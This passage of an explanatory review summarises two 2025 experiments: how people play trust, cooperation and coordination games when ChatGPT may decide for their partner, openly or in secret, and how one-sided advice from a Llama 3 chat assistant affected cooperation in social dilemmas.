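In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT could decide for their partner, who still received the money. In the conditions below, participants made two choices, one in case their partner decided and one in case ChatGPT decided for the partner. The study used an early 2023 version of ChatGPT.

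| Participant's choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner in the Trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returns to a trusting partner, out of 6 units | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most common option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Offers when dividing 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

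All these differences are significant. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people are more generous to a machine when a person receives its earnings. Here a person always received the earnings, but a gap still remained.

Exploitation can't explain all of the gap. In the coordination game, both players earned 5 units if they picked the same one of five planets and 2 if they didn't, so neither could gain at the other's expense. Participants seem to have been less sure what ChatGPT would pick. Their doubt was justified, because ChatGPT rarely chose the popular planet. Their caution was misplaced in the Stag Hunt, where ChatGPT always cooperated.

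The six-point gap in the Stag Hunt is the same size as the one Karpus and colleagues found between human and AI partners. Their gap could have been due to chance, but this one, based on 1,936 people, almost certainly isn't. Distrust therefore seems to explain part of the machine penalty, even if exploitation explains more of it in other games. However, each person chose for both cases, which draws attention to the difference between them and may have made the gaps larger.

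In another condition, participants knew that their partner could secretly let ChatGPT decide, but not whether the partner had done so. They behaved much as other participants did towards people, scoring 0.71 on an index of how much their choices benefited the players. Choices directed at people scored 0.69, and choices directed at ChatGPT scored 0.65. Partners secretly delegated 41 per cent of their decisions. If participants had adjusted for that, the index would have fallen to about 0.67. Participants seem instead to have acted as if their partners were deciding for themselves, although they expected many partners to delegate.

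This gives people a reason to hide their use of a machine, and they delegated slightly less when the other player would know (38 per cent). Hidden use was also unlikely to be detected. When a separate group of 647 people saw one human and one ChatGPT decision, they could identify ChatGPT's better than chance only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they were right 56 per cent of the time. They did better in most games when they also saw written reasons for the decisions.

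Openness about delegation thus had a drawback, much as disclosure did for the bots that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested. Letting people personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about their character didn't lessen it. Dvorak and colleagues recommend combining transparency with measures that build trust, such as independent testing. Participants never learned the results of their games, so the experiment can't show whether learning them would have made people warier of partners who might secretly be using ChatGPT.

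### Advice for only one side

A machine can also influence a conflict by giving advice and leaving the decision to the person. In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) gave one player in each pair a chat assistant based on Llama 3 8B, a small language model, and told both players who had it. They analyzed data from 484 people, each of whom played either the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma once.

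The study found no significant effect of assistance on cooperation, but it was too small to rule out a large one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 28 per cent of players with an assistant cooperated, compared with 48 per cent of players in the same role when neither side had one. With about 50 players in each group, this 20-point difference falls just short of significance (roughly *p* = 0.08). The assisted players' opponents, who had no assistant, cooperated 34 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 36 per cent when neither side had one.

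Assistance changed what people thought of each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, unassisted players saw their opponents as more competitive than assisted players did. In the Trust game, second players were less likely to predict cooperation when the first player had the assistant (53 per cent) than when neither player had it (82 per cent). Shen and colleagues interpret this as wariness of an assisted partner, but the figure fell further, to 43 per cent, when the second players had the assistant themselves. These percentages also come from only 69 people in all.

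Players followed the assistant's suggestion about two-thirds of the time, but Shen and colleagues don't report how often it suggested defecting. If it usually did, the fall in cooperation may have come from the advice itself. If it didn't, having an advantage over the other player may have been enough to make people less cooperative.
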